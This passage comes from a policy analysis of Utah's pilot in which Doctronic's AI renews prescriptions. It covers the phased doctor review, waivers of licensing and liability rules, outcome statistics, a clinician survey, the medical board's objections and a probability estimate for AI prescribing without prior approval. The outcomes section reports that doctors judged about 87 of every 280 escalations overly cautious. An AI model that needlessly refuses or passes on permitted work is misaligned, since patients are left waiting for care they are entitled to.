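| Phase | Patients | What a doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Reviews each renewal soon afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | Reviews a random sample |

The patient numbers come from Healthesystems. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company would check only 10 percent of cases.

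In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the licensing division promises not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also promises not to discipline a clinician who serves only as a renewal's "named prescriber" and never deals with the patient. A prescription can therefore carry the name of someone who doesn't answer to the licensing authority for it, which is close to the opposite of what Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend. Injured patients keep their right to sue.

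It was less clear whom they could sue successfully. Mello (2026), a law professor at Stanford, pointed out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, later listed changes to the terms "to clarify liability". Mello told Marketplace, in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), that courts had not settled the question, mostly because nobody had brought it to them.

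Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that in July Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. But Tanner (2026) reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that in November a practitioner was still authorising every request. So far, Doctronic's prediction that this barrier would give way has been too optimistic.

In October Utah approved a one-year trial in which an AI system writes first prescriptions for mild-to-moderate acne. Doctors must review every case, according to WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026), although the headline of TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes the AI as prescribing "without direct human oversight".

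Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies. A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). The Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI, has written a model state law that would license companies to treat patients with AI. Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions in 2026 and did not pass them. Under the latest version, a company would automatically receive a provisional two-year licence if the state did not decide on its application within 90 days, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). A requirement for prior permission usually keeps a system out until the regulator acts, but under this law a regulator that did nothing would let the system in.

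### How well the renewals have gone

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations and questioned the other 65 or so. A second doctor reviewed those and approved most of them, leaving about 22 that neither doctor had approved. The AI passed the remaining 280 requests to a doctor, and doctors thought about 87 of those escalations were overly cautious.

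If the doctors had signed every renewal the AI recommended, 91 percent of the outcomes would have been the same. So the AI is already making most of these decisions, though the doctors' questions show that they are doing more than signing its recommendations.

The figures are weaker evidence of safety. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has since begun an outside evaluation. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. But even if none of the 250 patients in phase one comes to serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, using the standard shortcut of 3/n for the upper limit when nothing has gone wrong in n cases. And because a doctor checks each renewal, the result would show how safe the AI and the doctor are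 together, not the AI alone.

There was even less evidence before launch. Doctronic's application cited its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its leading diagnosis matched the clinician's 81 percent of the time. That study tested diagnosis, which is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug.

### What clinicians think about liability

LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, surveyed 136 American clinicians who can prescribe. At most 5 percent supported letting AI issue new prescriptions, or renew high-risk drugs, without a clinician's sign-off. Support was highest, at 23.5 percent, for renewing low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions, which is the kind of work Doctronic does. About two-thirds would not permit any AI prescribing unless the system passed a case to a clinician whenever its confidence fell below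 a set level.

The survey also described a patient who had a serious reaction to a drug that an AI system had prescribed. Clinicians read four versions of the story and rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5. In every version, they held the developer, the regulator and the health system more responsible than the clinician and the patient. They accepted more responsibility themselves if the system had shown the case to a clinician who agreed with it, especially if the system had reported low confidence.

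In written comments, the main worry was that clinicians would be blamed by default. One respondent would never want to use AI if clinicians could be held responsible at all, and another wanted to be paid for taking on the liability. Most respondents came from a single university hospital system, so the percentages may not hold nationally. The survey also measures what clinicians want, which may not determine whether AI is used. Utah launched its trial without asking its medical board.

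### Which barriers apply to prescribing

Prior permission is the strongest barrier. Doctronic had offered its chatbot to the public since September 2023, and it started renewing prescriptions within three months of signing the agreement with Utah. Apparently, the law had kept it from starting sooner. Utah's waiver lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more, so it will run out by October 2027, or early 2028 if the state counts from the launch. After that, Doctronic will need a permanent rule.

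The FDA could also intervene, because the Utah agreement doesn't waive federal law. LaRocco and colleagues interpret January 2026 guidance as putting autonomous software under the FDA's authority, and the agency has not authorised any AI chatbot. But it has signalled that it will mostly leave the field alone under the current administration.

Doctors are organised and have an interest in the outcome. Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April 2026 to suspend the trial, complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a doctor was reviewing every renewal and that the board's role is advisory. The board has since formed a working group that helps vet new proposals, according to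 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The Cicero Institute's health policy director attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' fears for their income, but the doctors also have medical reasons. The board's chair, Alan Smith, noted that the list of drugs includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The American College of Physicians argued that agreement between the AI and its reviewers is not enough to show that the AI is safe to use alone.

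Liability and insurance look weaker as barriers. Patients know they are dealing with an AI, and pharmacists can see which renewals came from it, so an injured patient could trace the harm more easily than a rejected job applicant could. But most of the drugs are low-risk, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers its AI (Nolan, 2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*). A serious injury could change the price of that insurance or end it.

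### A probability for the claim

The prediction fails only if several things happen by the end of 2028. The percentages below are judgements, listed separately so a reader can change any of them.

The first step is a trial in which AI prescribes without prior approval by the end of 2027. Utah's trial has about an 85 percent chance of lasting long enough and, if it does, a 65 percent chance of reaching phase two, which gives 55 percent. If Utah doesn't get there, another state has about a 20 percent chance of doing so, which raises the total to 64 percent.

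| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps happen | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A trial drops prior approval by the end of 2027 | 64% | Doctors mostly agree with the AI, but phase one has lasted longer than Doctronic expected |
| A state adopts a permanent rule that allows it | 40% | Legislatures have two more yearly sessions, but Idaho and Iowa did not pass such bills and doctors object |
| No federal agency or court stops it | 85% | The FDA is holding back, and the next president takes office only in January 2029 |
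| A company gets insurance and starts by the end of 2028 | 75% | Doctronic already has cover, but a new law may take effect late |

Multiplying the four figures gives about 16 percent. A state could also pass a permanent rule without an earlier trial. If the chance of that is 10 percent when the first step fails, it adds about 2 percentage points. The total chance of failure is therefore roughly 18 percent, which leaves the prediction an 82 percent chance of coming true.

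The second step is the least certain. The prediction would have about a 90 percent chance of coming true if the chance of a permanent rule were 20 percent, and about a 73 percent chance if it were 60 percent. California's record with driverless taxis supports the 60 percent figure, since Cruise went from a pilot permit to a full one in a year. But California's regulator could already grant both permits, while Utah's AI office can only waive the rules temporarily.

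Even if the prediction comes true, its stated reason would explain only part of the outcome. Licensing law kept Doctronic from renewing prescriptions until Utah waived it. But the agreement already allows the later phases, so the long first phase probably reflects doubts about safety more than a need to hold someone responsible for each prescription.

If Utah moves to phase two, the first step becomes certain and the chance that the prediction fails rises to about 26 percent. A serious injury followed by FDA action would cut that chance to a few percent.
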